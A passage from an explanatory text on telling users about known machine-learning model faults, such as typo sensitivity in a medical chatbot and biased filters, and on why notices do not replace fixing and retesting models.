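A notice works only for people who read it, remember it and act on it. In the earlier example, typos caused eight extra pieces of bad advice per 1,000 messages. If half of the affected patients read a notice and half of those correct their spelling, the notice would prevent two of the eight. Halving the model's sensitivity to typos would prevent four, without requiring patients to do anything. A notice also puts the burden on the people the fault already harms, such as patients who write in a second language.

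Cabrera and colleagues explain why developers often don't simply fix a known fault. In one interview study, practitioners found that fixing one problem could make a model fail in unrelated ways. Practitioners in another study avoided or limited updates for fear of breaking something. The training data needed for a fix, such as recordings of rare accents, can also be expensive or hard to find. Describing the fault to users can protect them while developers work on it.

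Deleting a feature from the data also may not be enough to make a model ignore it. In the loan experiment, an applicant's university could reveal her gender to a model that had no direct access to it. Removing a feature also loses any useful information it carries. A cancer program that ignored the stroma would match the traditional folk theory better but might predict survival less well. It makes more sense to tell doctors why the stroma matters and at which hospitals the program has worked.

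Developers can sometimes change the model's input instead of the model. For example, a spelling corrector would remove most typos before a medical chatbot processed them. It would need careful testing, because replacing an unusual drug name with a common one could do more harm than the typo.

If a model should not use a feature, telling users about it does not remove the need to change the model. Telling members of a minority that an abuse filter is more likely to remove their posts would help them predict its behaviour, but the filter would still remove their innocent posts.

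Users need a new notice when the model changes, because the old one may now be wrong. Cabrera and colleagues suggest that developers rerun their tests on every updated model and revise the descriptions to match. Otherwise, someone who learned to overrule the wolf program when a photo shows snow would keep doing so after the developers fixed it.
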